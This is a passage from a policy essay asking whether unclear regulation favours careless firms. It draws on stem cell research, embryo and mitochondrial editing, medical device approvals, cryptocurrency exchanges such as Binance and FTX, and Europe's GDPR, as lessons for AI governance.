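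The best-known departure was that of Roger Pedersen, a stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, who left for the United Kingdom in 2001, during the first of these periods. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, notes that Pedersen decided to leave before Bush announced the policy and gave political uncertainty as a main reason.

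Britain allowed embryo research that the United States would not fund, but it also regulated that research. Since 1990, British law had required a license for any research on human embryos, whether publicly or privately funded, and had made it a crime to work without one. The United States had no comparable federal license for privately funded work, and *International Stem Cell Collaboration* describes it as slow to adopt any comprehensive policy on embryos. Pedersen therefore moved to a country where his work would be supervised more closely but could continue with more certainty. His move is the opposite of what the selection claim predicts, though he is only one scientist.

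Aaron Levine, a policy researcher then at Princeton, tried to measure whether others were likely to follow. Levine surveyed stem cell scientists across the United States and, for comparison, biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) reproduces the main results, which cover the 12 months before the survey:

- Stem cell scientists who ran their own laboratories were 1.6 times more likely than other laboratory heads to have received at least one job offer.
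- They were 5.3 times more likely to have received an offer from abroad, and 7.5 times more likely to have received offers both at home and abroad. About 12% of American stem cell laboratory heads had offers of both kinds.
- Among scientists at all levels, nearly 34% of the offers to stem cell researchers were for jobs in California, compared with 11% of the offers to other researchers.

These figures count job offers, not moves, and an offer depends as much on the employer as on the scientist. Stem cell research was fashionable, and well-funded universities would have tried to recruit its leading researchers even if American policy had been friendly. Levine also surveyed scientists during the Bush years, when the policy was clear, so any push the survey detected came more from strict rules than from uncertainty about them.

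California is a good test of what attracted scientists, because it permitted and funded stem cell research without offering much legal certainty. Its voters approved $3 billion for the research in November 2004, but lawsuits delayed the program, and Levine warned that federal law might override state policies like this one. If scientists had mainly wanted settled rules, California should have attracted them less.

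*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, another of Levine's studies, found that permissive policies were a statistically significant predictor of which countries the scientists preferred. But a country that permits the research may still supervise it closely, as Britain does. China, a more obvious candidate for a country with lax oversight, appealed to American scientists in all biomedical fields, not just those working on stem cells. Its appeal was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora, so personal ties probably mattered more than the law.

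Clear rules can also make people want to leave. In *Follow the Money* (Russo, 2005), the German stem cell scientist Oliver Brüstle said he thought about moving "every day". He knew what German law required and found it suffocating. It prohibited scientists from creating new stem cell lines and let them import only lines that predated 2002.

If many leading scientists had left the United States, American research should have suffered. Furman and colleagues found that the effect of the 2001 policy weakened over time and that faculty publications in elite journals didn't decline in the long run. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no fall in the American share of the field's publications either, although the policy may have delayed some work at first. It points to funding from state governments, which in some years spent more on stem cells than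 the NIH did. Much of the research seems to have stayed in the United States with money from other sources.

The second period of uncertainty began in August 2010. The Obama administration had expanded funding the year before, but a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, blocked all of it while considering a lawsuit arguing that the new policy broke the ban on funding the destruction of embryos. An appeals court suspended his order within weeks and overturned it in April 2011. Between those two rulings, scientists could get federal money under the same conditions as before but didn't know whether a court would stop it again. This makes the period an unusually clear example of uncertainty without a change in strictness.

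Levine surveyed 370 American scientists that November (Nature, *US stem cell research harmed by uncertainty*, 2011). According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 14% said they were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 12% said uncertainty about policy was impeding their research, and 9% were shifting future work away from embryonic stem cells. Some had put off hiring or had trouble with collaborations. Georgia Tech, by then Levine's employer, added that the problems also affected some scientists who used other kinds of cells. Levine said the results contradicted Judge Lamberth's suggestion that the order would make little difference to researchers.

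The survey depends on what scientists said about their own plans, and they had an interest in describing the lawsuit as harmful. Still, the pattern matches the theory of investment under uncertainty. Levine didn't find, or look for, a less careful group picking up the work that the others had postponed. Investigators found that the field's most famous wrongdoer, the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, had fraudulently claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. His case doesn't support the selection claim, because he rose to fame while American policy was clear and with generous support from the South Korean government.

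### Embryos, clinics and foreign countries

Reproductive medicine fits the selection claim more closely. For about a decade, Congress has attached a rider to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering proposals for clinical studies with gene-edited embryos. A clinic can't legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo without the FDA's permission, so the rider is effectively a ban, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains. The rider also covers mitochondrial replacement, a technique for preventing certain inherited diseases. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. Doctors move the mother's chromosomes into a donor egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people.

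In April 2016 a Jordanian woman gave birth to the first baby conceived with one version of this technique. She carried a mitochondrial disease that had killed two of her children. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, led the team that made the embryo there and sent it to Mexico, where doctors implanted it. Zhang said that Mexico had no rules. Two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, argued in 2017 that he was mistaken. By their reading, Mexican regulations allowed research on assisted fertilization only to treat infertility that had no other solution, and this woman could conceive.

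The clear American ban gave Zhang a reason to go abroad, and an even clearer one would have given him the same reason. Mexico was usable because its law was in doubt. Only one step of the procedure moved there. The clinic, the doctors and most of the work stayed in New York, and in 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States.

Britain allowed the same technique under a clear rule. Parliament legalized mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but each clinic needed a license and the regulator had to approve each patient. A team in Newcastle received the first license in 2017 and announced eight births in July 2025. Zhang didn't wait for a regulator, which gave him a lead of about nine years over that announcement. But doctors learned less from his case, because the parents declined further testing of the boy's mitochondrial DNA unless there was a medical need, while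 the British program planned long-term monitoring of the children.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. He Jiankui worked in Shenzhen and, unlike Zhang, didn't go abroad to escape the law. Chinese ministries had prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003, but their rules carried no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court found him guilty of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison.

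The court also found that He Jiankui's team had forged ethics approval, which people don't usually do if they think they are allowed to go ahead. The main legal uncertainty was therefore whether he would be punished. He may have believed that the authorities would forgive or even celebrate him. If so, vague enforcement helped a careless scientist act while more cautious ones held back. There is strong independent evidence that he was careless, including the verdict and the scientific consensus that the technique wasn't ready for pregnancies. But he gained nothing lasting from going first, and in 2021 China made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific crime.

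The latest candidates are start-ups. Undark describes several that want to edit embryos, and some have considered working abroad:

- Preventive, which says it is researching whether doctors can safely correct devastating genetic conditions before birth, has considered experiments outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.
- Bootstrap Bio, whose website also talks about genes for height and intelligence, has considered gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras known for its loose regulation of clinical studies.
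- Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, suggested at a 2025 conference in Berkeley that someone with enough money could probably implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. Three professional groups had estimated a month earlier that it would take much more than a decade to do the research needed to understand the risks fully.

Origin Genomics has taken a different line, promising to operate only in the United States. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported in September that it was testing its technology on cells in New York. Its founder, Cathy Tie, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to edit embryos "in the light, with transparency". She was then running an earlier company, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute with her co-founder. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s”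 Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie has pointed to state "right to try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA hasn't approved, as a way around the federal ban. The center campaigns against editing embryos for reproduction, so it isn't a neutral source. But if its account is right, Origin is relying on an untested legal argument in the United States, while its competitors consider testing the law abroad.

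So far these are plans, and nobody has shown that embryo editing has moved to the Emirates or Honduras. The American ban is an obvious cause of the companies' interest in going abroad. The ban's future is uncertain, since some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might end it out of dislike for regulation. A company that expected the ban to end would have a reason to stay and wait.

A plan to work abroad also does not prove that a company is careless. Preventive has considered going abroad, but its advisers include a co-inventor of one of the more precise editing methods. Another adviser, the fertility specialist Paula Amato, told Undark that some people in these companies were naive about what could go wrong.

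### Medical devices and the cost of going first

Some laws bar companies from selling a product until a regulator approves it. Unclear rules may then hurt a different group of companies than the selection claim implies. Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied FDA approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007 and compared the first device of each new type with the next company's. The first device spent 34% longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies that pioneers waited about 28 months and followers about 21.

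Looking for the reason, Stern found that a device's technological novelty had little to do with how long approval took. Procedure mattered much more. Once the FDA had published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how it would judge one, approval times for later devices fell by about 40%. This result separates the effect of unclear rules from that of strict ones better than most studies do, because the guidance clarified how to apply without necessarily requiring a safer device.

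Delay is expensive, and small companies are less able to afford it. Stern estimated that a delay of this length could cost about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue. A later version of *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* puts the cost at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Financially constrained firms tended to let others go first, and their share was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

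This is the reverse of the worked example, where developer B launched first because it had less to lose. The outcomes differ because B faced a ruling only after launch, while a device maker needs permission before it earns anything, so having little money makes it cautious. Unclear rules are therefore much more likely to favor risk-takers when companies can launch before regulators rule.

This sometimes happens with health apps. Landers, Vayena and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in translation*, gathered the views of 46 people involved in digital health in Switzerland, including drug companies, start-ups, regulators, insurers and patient groups. Some made almost exactly the selection claim, saying that drug companies held back when the rules were unclear because they had stricter internal processes and a reputation to protect, which left more of the field to start-ups. Participants also suggested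 that many innovators launched without contacting a regulator first. One start-up's chief executive still didn't know which class of medical device its product belonged to, and said that other start-ups had recommended avoiding heavily regulated routes.

This is a useful description of how the mechanism might work, but it is opinion. More participants came from drug and device companies (20%) than from start-ups (15%), and the study didn't compare the safety of their products. Some participants blamed the complexity of the rules as well as the uncertainty, and a small company may avoid a complicated process even if it understands the rules perfectly.

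Small companies also aren't necessarily more dangerous. Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, found that loosening American rules for medical devices led to more and better inventions, especially from smaller and less experienced firms, without increasing severe adverse events. These events declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more legal liability. The findings concern strict rules rather than uncertain ones, but they are relevant to which companies gain.

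### How AI differs

AI developers are less tied to one place than biotechnology companies were. Biogen needed a building, a sewer connection and a location near Harvard or MIT, and lenders wouldn't finance a laboratory that a city might close. An AI developer needs data centers, which are also expensive and hard to move, but it can copy a finished model and run it in another country. Local rules like those that gave builders confidence in Cambridge might still attract a data center but have little influence on where people use the models.

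The need for patients also limits how fast a careless clinic can grow. Zhang's procedure needed a woman willing to go through it, an egg donor, and a clinic that would implant the embryo, and the result was one child. An AI developer can offer a model to millions of people on launch day, so a rival that waits for the law to become clear could lose far more customers than the doctors in Newcastle lost to Zhang.

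Older medical rules also still applied where the new ones were vague. China had no specific crime of editing embryos, but it convicted He Jiankui under a law against practicing medicine without a license. Doctors can lose the license they need to work, while AI engineers don't need one. Private institutions can also refuse to help. The Broad Institute, which controls important gene-editing patents, told Undark that its written licenses for the technology prohibit using it to make heritable changes in humans.

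Scientists who want recognition usually need a journal to publish their work, and no journal published He Jiankui's account of the twins. Journals are an imperfect check, since a fertility journal did publish Zhang's results in 2017. AI developers don't depend on journals in the same way. They can release a model and describe it on their own websites the same day, even if no outside scientist thinks it is ready.

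## Cryptocurrency: token sales and exchanges leaving the United States

Cryptocurrency is a better test than biotechnology of whether unclear rules favor companies with little to lose. Cryptocurrency companies, like AI developers, could usually launch before finding out whether they had broken the law, whereas biotechnology companies that needed a permit had to get it first. The evidence about who was careless is also unusually good, because several of the largest cryptocurrency companies faced criminal charges. A great deal of trading took place on badly run exchanges outside American supervision, but the worst of these exchanges broke laws that were clear.

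A token is a unit of digital value recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Bitcoin is the oldest example. A start-up can raise money by creating a new token and selling it to the public, which is called an initial coin offering. An exchange is a company where customers trade tokens. Most exchanges also hold their customers' tokens and cash, so customers can lose them if the exchange is careless or dishonest.

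In the United States, anyone who sells a security to the public must register the sale and publish financial information, or qualify for an exemption. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that securities include any scheme in which people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Many tokens seem to fit, because buyers hope the founders will build something that makes the token valuable. Others don't, and judges have disagreed about the cases in between. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that the company Ripple had not sold securities when it sold its token on exchanges. Eighteen days later, another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning in a different case.

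The law on money laundering was much clearer. In 2013 the US Treasury told exchanges that they counted as money transmitters, which must register, check for money laundering and report suspicious transactions.

### Token sales after the DAO Report

In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO, which ran on computer code instead of managers, sold tokens worth about $150 million. An attacker then drained about a third of the money. On July 25, 2017, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, concluded in a report that the tokens were securities, but it brought no charges.

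The DAO Report left open which other token sales involved securities. The SEC (2017) said in announcing the report that this would depend on "the facts and circumstances" of each sale. The next day, the law firm Debevoise told its clients in *SEC Enforcement Provides Clarity on When a Blockchain Token Is a Security* (2017) that not all tokens were securities and that any sale would need careful analysis.

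*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) offers evidence on whether token sales then left the United States. The study assigned 2,276 offerings from 2014 to 2021 to eight regions, mainly by where the issuer was registered, and compared the change in monthly offerings in Europe after the report with the change elsewhere. Europe went from 2.6 offerings a month to 18.7, while the average for the other seven regions went from 0.5 to 2.7. The study's main result is that Europe's increase was larger by 13.9 offerings a month.

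That number exaggerates the shift. Token sales boomed everywhere in 2017 and 2018, and a region that starts five times as large will add more offerings even if every region grows at the same rate. Europe's monthly count grew about 7.2 times and the other regions' about 5.4 times. If Europe had grown at the other regions' rate, it would have had about 14 offerings a month, so the general boom leaves about 4.5 a month unexplained. One of the study's alternative models, which compares growth rates, gives the same result, with Europe about 32% above where it would otherwise have been. Europe's share of all offerings rose from 43% to 50%.

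If American rules had driven this shift, North America should have lost ground. Sharma and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the other regions, and North America came out about 1.3 offerings a month ahead. This is also a comparison of counts, so North America's share may still have fallen, but the result doesn't look like a mass departure. Some of Europe's new business may have come from Asia, where China banned token offerings in September 2017 and South Korea announced a ban later that month. Leaving Asia out of the comparison barely changes the result, but that can't show where Asian projects went.

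The timing suggests issuers were responding more to enforcement than to uncertainty. American law had been unclear for years, yet Europe wasn't pulling ahead of other regions in the year before the report. It did so only after the SEC said it would apply securities law to tokens. Clear European rules can't explain the first departures either, because Switzerland's regulator didn't publish its main guidelines until February 2018. The study treats the report as both a clarification and a warning of enforcement. It suggests the report may have increased uncertainty, and doesn't claim to prove that the report caused the shift.

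The study also tracks where issuers registered more reliably than where they worked. A team in California that sold tokens through a Swiss foundation would count as European. Excluding Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, all popular places to register, lowers the estimate from 13.9 to 5.7. The study has no data on fraud or failed projects, so it can't show whether the issuers that chose Europe were less careful than the ones that stayed.

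### New York's BitLicense

In June 2015 New York's financial regulator finalized a rule specifically for cryptocurrency. It required companies to get a license, called the BitLicense, to hold or exchange cryptocurrency for New Yorkers. A licensed exchange had to check its customers' identities, guard against money laundering, keep enough capital and employ a security team.

According to Reason, 22 companies applied and 10 cut off their New York customers instead. Those that left included Kraken, Bitfinex, Poloniex, Paxful and ShapeShift. WAMC, a public radio station, listed Coinbase, itBit, Coinsetter and Bitreserve among those that stayed.

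Most of the companies that left complained about cost, which is an objection to the rule's strictness. Kraken said that complying would cost more than its New York business was worth, and LocalBitcoins said it couldn't afford to apply. The rule also created some uncertainty, because the state could grant start-ups a temporary license but didn't have to. A critic quoted by Bitcoin Magazine thought this was probably too uncertain for start-ups and investors to plan around. The head of Coinsetter told Fortune (2015) that the company had seriously considered not applying. He disliked the rule, but he didn't want the legal risk of ignoring it and thought a license might reassure customers.

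The state was slow to grant licenses. Nearly three years later, Wieczner (2018) reported that only four companies had them, and the head of ShapeShift called the system "an absolute failure". But existing companies that had applied on time could keep operating while they waited, as Coinbase did for about 17 months, so the delay didn't force them to give up their customers.

Very little activity moved. Kraken stayed in San Francisco and went on serving most of the country, and Bitfinex was already in Hong Kong. New Yorkers lost access to some exchanges, and the exchanges lost some customers. The later records of the two groups say more about who was careful:

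| Company | Choice in New York | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex | Left | New York's attorney general found in 2021 that it had hidden the apparent loss of about $850 million |
| Poloniex | Left | Paid more than $10 million in 2021 to settle SEC charges that it ran an unregistered exchange |
| Paxful | Left | A co-founder pleaded guilty in 2024 to failing to maintain money-laundering controls |
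| Kraken | Left | Paid about $362,000 in 2022 for letting users in Iran trade, and $30 million in 2023 to settle an SEC case |
| Coinbase | BitLicense, 2017 | Agreed in 2023 to pay a $50 million penalty for weak money-laundering controls |
| itBit, now Paxos | State trust charter, 2015 | Agreed in 2025 to pay a $26.5 million penalty over failures that included its oversight of dealings with Binance |
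| Gemini | State trust charter, 2015 | Agreed in 2024 to return at least $1.1 billion to customers of a failed lending program |

The companies that left New York have a somewhat worse record, but Kraken's is much better than Bitfinex's, and Gemini's customers waited more than a year for their money despite its New York charter. New York also inspects the companies it licenses, so it is more likely to find their mistakes.

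Poloniex best illustrates how unclear rules can reward a company for taking legal risks. The SEC found that Poloniex employees had wanted to be "aggressive" about listing new tokens to gain market share, even if some might be securities. For much of that time, though, Poloniex belonged to Circle, the first company to receive a BitLicense.

### Coinbase, FTX and Binance

Coinbase, founded in San Francisco in 2012, stayed in the United States and listed its shares on an American stock exchange in 2021. In July 2022 it asked the SEC to write rules for tokens and sent it 50 questions. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange and rejected the request that December. In January 2025 an appeals court ruled that the SEC hadn't explained its refusal properly, but didn't order the agency to write any rules. The SEC dropped its lawsuit the next month.

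Coinbase listed tokens without waiting for regulators to clarify the rules, and the SEC later called some of them securities. But in 2021, after the SEC threatened to sue, Coinbase dropped a plan to pay customers interest for lending out their tokens. Celsius, which already offered a similar product, continued. It collapsed in 2022 owing customers about $4.7 billion, and a judge later sentenced its founder to 12 years in prison for fraud.

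The Coinbase and Celsius case is some of the best evidence for the selection claim in the industry, because Coinbase held back over a legal question while Celsius, a much less careful company, stayed in the market. But nobody has shown that Coinbase's decision sent customers to Celsius. The case also doesn't show careless companies leaving the United States, since Celsius had moved its headquarters from London to New Jersey in 2021, blaming regulatory uncertainty in Britain.

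Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in Hong Kong in 2019, after moving his trading firm, Alameda Research, there from California. In September 2021 FTX moved its headquarters to the Bahamas, which had recently passed a law specifically for cryptocurrency exchanges. Bankman-Fried said this legal framework was one of the attractions, so by his own account he was looking for clear rules. But FTX secretly let Alameda spend customers' deposits, and it went bankrupt in November 2022. A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The judge found that customers had lost $8 billion and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

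Binance, the largest exchange in the world, began in China in 2017 and left after the Chinese government banned exchanges that September. It then operated from Japan until the Japanese regulator warned it for being unregistered. For years afterwards its founder, Changpeng Zhao, refused to say where its headquarters were. In 2019 Binance blocked American customers from its main exchange and opened a smaller one for them, but it helped some of the most valuable of them get around the block.

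In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to operating without a license, failing to maintain effective controls against money laundering and breaking American sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Until 2021 many customers could open an account with just an email address. The Treasury found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, including some connected to terrorist groups and ransomware. Prosecutors said Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission." He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

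On this evidence Coinbase was the most careful of the three, but it was not especially careful about money laundering. New York found that by late 2021 Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about possibly suspicious transactions. In 2025 Ireland's central bank fined Coinbase's European business €21.5 million for failing to properly monitor more than 30 million transactions. No court or regulator has found that Coinbase spent its customers' money, and Binance did not admit to this in its guilty plea, so FTX's crime was different in kind.

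Business that American law reserved for registered companies did go to Binance. In a separate settlement with the US commodities regulator, Binance had to give up $1.35 billion in trading fees it had earned illegally. Coinbase, a relatively careful company, also moved some business abroad. In 2023 it opened an exchange in Bermuda where customers outside the United States could trade a type of derivative it couldn't then offer at home.

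### Fake trading on unlicensed exchanges

Court cases cover only the companies that prosecutors investigated. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) made a wider comparison by looking for fake trades on 29 exchanges. In wash trading, the same party is both buyer and seller, so the trade changes nothing except the reported volume. An exchange might do this because customers prefer busy markets and many websites ranked exchanges by volume. The study estimated that an exchange could move up 46 places by faking 70% of its volume.

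The data covered about 448 million trades between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges had permission to operate from New York's regulator, and the study classed the other 26 as unregulated. It used three tests:

- The first digits of trade sizes should follow a pattern known as Benford's law, in which about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9.
- People tend to trade round amounts, such as half a bitcoin, while a program generating fake trades often doesn't.
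- Very large trades should become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases.

Trading on the three licensed exchanges fit the expected patterns. The ten best-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20% of the tests for those patterns, and the 16 lesser-known ones failed more than 60%.

The study estimated fake trading by taking the ratio of unrounded to round trades on the licensed exchanges and counting any unrounded trades above that ratio on other exchanges as fake. By this measure, an average of 77.5% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fake, with a median of 79.1%. Binance, Huobi and OKEx (now OKX) looked much more like licensed exchanges in most of the tests, but the study still estimated that more than half of their volume was fake on average.

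This method assumes that the licensed exchanges were honest, so it can't detect the fake trading that sometimes happened there. Cong and colleagues note that Coinbase later paid a fine for wash trading that had happened several years earlier. Exchanges whose customers used an unusual amount of automated trading might also look worse than they were. But a difference this large across three separate tests is hard to explain without a lot of fake trading.

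The study also suggests that most trading took place outside close supervision. Licensed exchanges handled less than 1% of transactions in 2019. Even if 77.5% of the trading elsewhere was fake, their share of genuine trading would still have been under 5%.

None of this shows that uncertainty caused the cheating. The BitLicense was demanding, but by 2019 it was fairly well understood. An exchange that intended to fake most of its volume had an obvious reason to avoid inspection, and the companies that applied for the license may have been more honest to begin with.

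### China's ban on mining

Even a clear rule can push activity abroad. In May 2021 China's government called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, the process in which computers compete to add entries to the ledger and earn new bitcoins. Provinces soon began shutting down mining operations, and a full national ban followed in September.

China had about 46% of the world's mining capacity in April 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By July its reported share was zero. The United States became the largest mining country, with about 35% of capacity by August, and Kazakhstan also gained a large share. Some miners stayed in China and hid, and the center estimated that China's share was back up to about a fifth by early 2022.

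The move made Bitcoin's electricity dirtier at first. In 2022, Alex de Vries and colleagues estimated in the journal *Joule* that the share from renewable sources fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021. Miners lost access to cheap hydropower in southwestern China and used more gas in the United States and coal in Kazakhstan. The carbon emitted per unit of electricity rose by about 17%.

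The effect may not have lasted. A Cambridge center survey published in 2025 put the share from renewable and nuclear power at about 52%, but the companies that responded had slightly under half of the network's capacity, most of it in North America.

China's ban therefore moved an industry quickly, and by one measure the industry behaved worse in its new locations. Uncertainty had little to do with this, though people often blame unclear rules for such effects. If an exchange leaves the United States and then behaves badly, we can't conclude from the departure alone that American law was too vague.

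### Would careless exchanges have gone abroad anyway?

A skeptic could argue that companies like Binance and FTX wanted weak supervision and would have avoided American regulators however clear the rules were. A lot of evidence supports this. Binance left China because of a ban, and American law on money laundering had been clear for four years before Binance opened. Stealing from customers, which destroyed FTX, is illegal everywhere. Bankman-Fried also chose a country with a new law written for exchanges and lobbied Congress for clearer American rules, so he doesn't seem to have been avoiding clear rules.

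For comparison, Japan started registering cryptocurrency exchanges under a specific law in 2017. Despite these clear rules, Binance operated there without registering and received warnings in 2018 and 2021. It got a regulated business in Japan only by buying a registered exchange in 2022.

They did protect customers, however. FTX also owned an exchange in Japan, where the law required it to keep customers' assets separate from its own. That exchange resumed withdrawals in February 2023, while customers of the main exchange had to wait for the bankruptcy court. LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX had bought in 2021, could also pay its customers. The US commodities regulator supervised it and required similar separation. The same careless owner did far less damage where a regulator enforced strict rules about customers' money.

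American uncertainty could still have helped offshore exchanges by holding back their more careful competitors, as it did when Coinbase dropped its lending product. The three conditions under which unclear rules favor careless companies were at least partly met. Coinbase, as an American public company, had more exposure than an exchange without a known address. Companies that waited risked losing customers to those that didn't. The SEC's final decisions on securities law depended little on how careful a company had been. Between February and May 2025, under a new administration, the agency dropped its cases against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance.

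But much of the offshore business was in derivatives, which American law already regulated strictly. An exchange needed approval from the commodities regulator to offer them to ordinary Americans, and clearer rules about which tokens were securities wouldn't have changed that. Uncertainty probably gave careless exchanges some extra business, but it is very unlikely to account for most of their growth.

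### What happened after governments wrote rules

The European Union has gone furthest toward replacing uncertainty with a single set of rules. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires any crypto company that serves European customers to get a license from one member state, valid across the union. Existing companies had until July 1, 2026, at the latest, to get one. Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026) reported that by May, fewer than one in five of the more than 1,200 registered companies had a license. Some of the unlicensed companies may have been tiny or inactive, and the count doesn't show how much business they had or how careful they were.

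Coinbase and Kraken got their licenses in 2025. Binance applied in Greece but withdrew in June 2026, a few weeks before the deadline. It told Unlock Blockchain that its application met the requirements and that it withdrew because of uncertainty about timing. Unlock Blockchain also reported that regulators in Greece, Ireland and Latvia had concerns about how Binance was run and its past legal trouble. In July its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, told Reuters that Binance was talking to other European regulators. If the regulators' concerns caused the delay, a clear rule was working against a company with a criminal record, which is the opposite of the effect the selection claim attributes to unclear rules.

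A single EU rulebook didn't end jurisdiction shopping, though, because companies can still choose which member country licenses them. Malta licensed OKX in January 2025. The next month, OKX pleaded guilty in the United States to operating without a license and agreed to pay more than $500 million. In July, the EU's markets regulator reviewed Malta's approval of a company it didn't name and concluded that Malta should have examined it more thoroughly. Technology companies had found it similarly useful to choose Ireland under Europe's privacy law.

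MiCA had a clearer effect on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In 2021 American authorities found that Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, had made false claims about the money backing its token. Tether decided not to seek European approval, and by March 2025 the main exchanges had stopped offering its token to European customers. Its competitor Circle had a French license by then. MiCA made Tether's token harder for Europeans to buy but did little to change the company, which moved its headquarters to El Salvador and kept most of its business.

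The United States passed its own stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It requires issuers to back every token with cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and to publish their holdings monthly. Foreign issuers can qualify if their home country has comparable rules. Tether responded by launching a separate token for Americans in January 2026 through a federally chartered bank, while continuing to issue its main token from El Salvador. The law takes full effect by January 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether it makes issuers more careful.

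Congress still hasn't settled when a token is a security. The Clarity Act, which would split responsibility for tokens between the securities and commodities regulators, passed the House in July 2025. But a motion to take up the bill failed 49–50 in the Senate on September 15, 2026, which Nam (2026) called a "stinging defeat" in *This bill could reshape crypto in America*. In late October, EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) described the bill as still awaiting action.

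OKX, a large exchange, opened an American headquarters in California in April 2025, two months after its guilty plea. Congress had not yet passed a law explaining which tokens were securities, but the SEC had begun dropping its cases against exchanges.

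## Data protection: where companies settled under Europe's privacy law

Years before crypto companies sought European licenses in Malta, many of the world's largest technology companies had similarly come under a single privacy regulator in Ireland. Europe's privacy law covers any company that serves people in Europe, so a company that moves abroad must still comply unless it gives up its European users. Some companies chose their regulator, some changed which subsidiary held their users' contracts, and a few ignored the European authorities. Small firms lost market share when the law took effect, but cost explains this better than unclear rules. The firms that gained share were larger, and there is little sign that they were more careful.

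### A law that follows the user

The EU adopted the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) in April 2016 and began applying it on May 25, 2018. It limits what organizations may do with personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Article 3 covers every company with an establishment in the EU, even if the company processes the data elsewhere. It also covers companies with no establishment there if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. That makes the GDPR a market-access rule, and the EU's AI Act has a similar reach. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

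Many of the law's terms are vague. For example, a company can use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the rights of the people concerned, and it has to make that judgment itself before any regulator does. Foreign websites also didn't know when they counted as targeting Europeans, and regulators only issued guidance on this six months after the law took effect. AI developers face similar doubts. In December 2024 Europe's data protection authorities jointly said that a developer might be able to rely on legitimate interest to train a model on personal data, but that this would depend on the case.

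A company with users across Europe could have faced about 30 national authorities, each with its own reading of these terms. Article 56, *Competence of the lead supervisory authority*, therefore makes the authority in the country of the company's main European establishment the lead authority for its cross-border activities. The other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and a board of all the authorities settles disputes. A company with no European establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately.

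### Why so many companies answer to Ireland

The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead GDPR regulator for companies including Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X. Most of them had settled in Ireland before the GDPR made a base there more useful. Google opened its European headquarters in Dublin in 2003 and Facebook in 2008, when Ireland already offered low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce.

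TikTok's timing is more suggestive. The company set up its European base in Ireland in 2020, while the Dutch authority was investigating how it handled children's data. The next year, the Dutch authority fined TikTok €750,000 for a violation that had already ended and left the rest of the case to its Irish counterpart.

Critics say the Irish commission is lenient and slow. In 2021 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. There is good evidence of leniency in some early cases, but the other authorities insisted on tougher penalties, so choosing Ireland did not reliably keep a company's fines small. The Irish commission proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for not telling users enough about how it used their data, and the other authorities made it raise the fine to €225 million. In 2023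 the Irish commission wanted to stop Meta from sending Europeans' data to the United States but not to fine it. The other authorities insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

A company that wanted time would have had more success. On September 21, 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million for how it had handled people's location data. The inquiry began in February 2020 and covered conduct going back to May 2018. The decision took more than six and a half years, much longer than developer B in the worked example would wait. Google has much more at stake than B, but few companies would hold back a product for that long to find out whether it was legal.

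Collecting the money takes even longer. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) gives these figures, as of January 2026:

| Year of decision | Fines imposed | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
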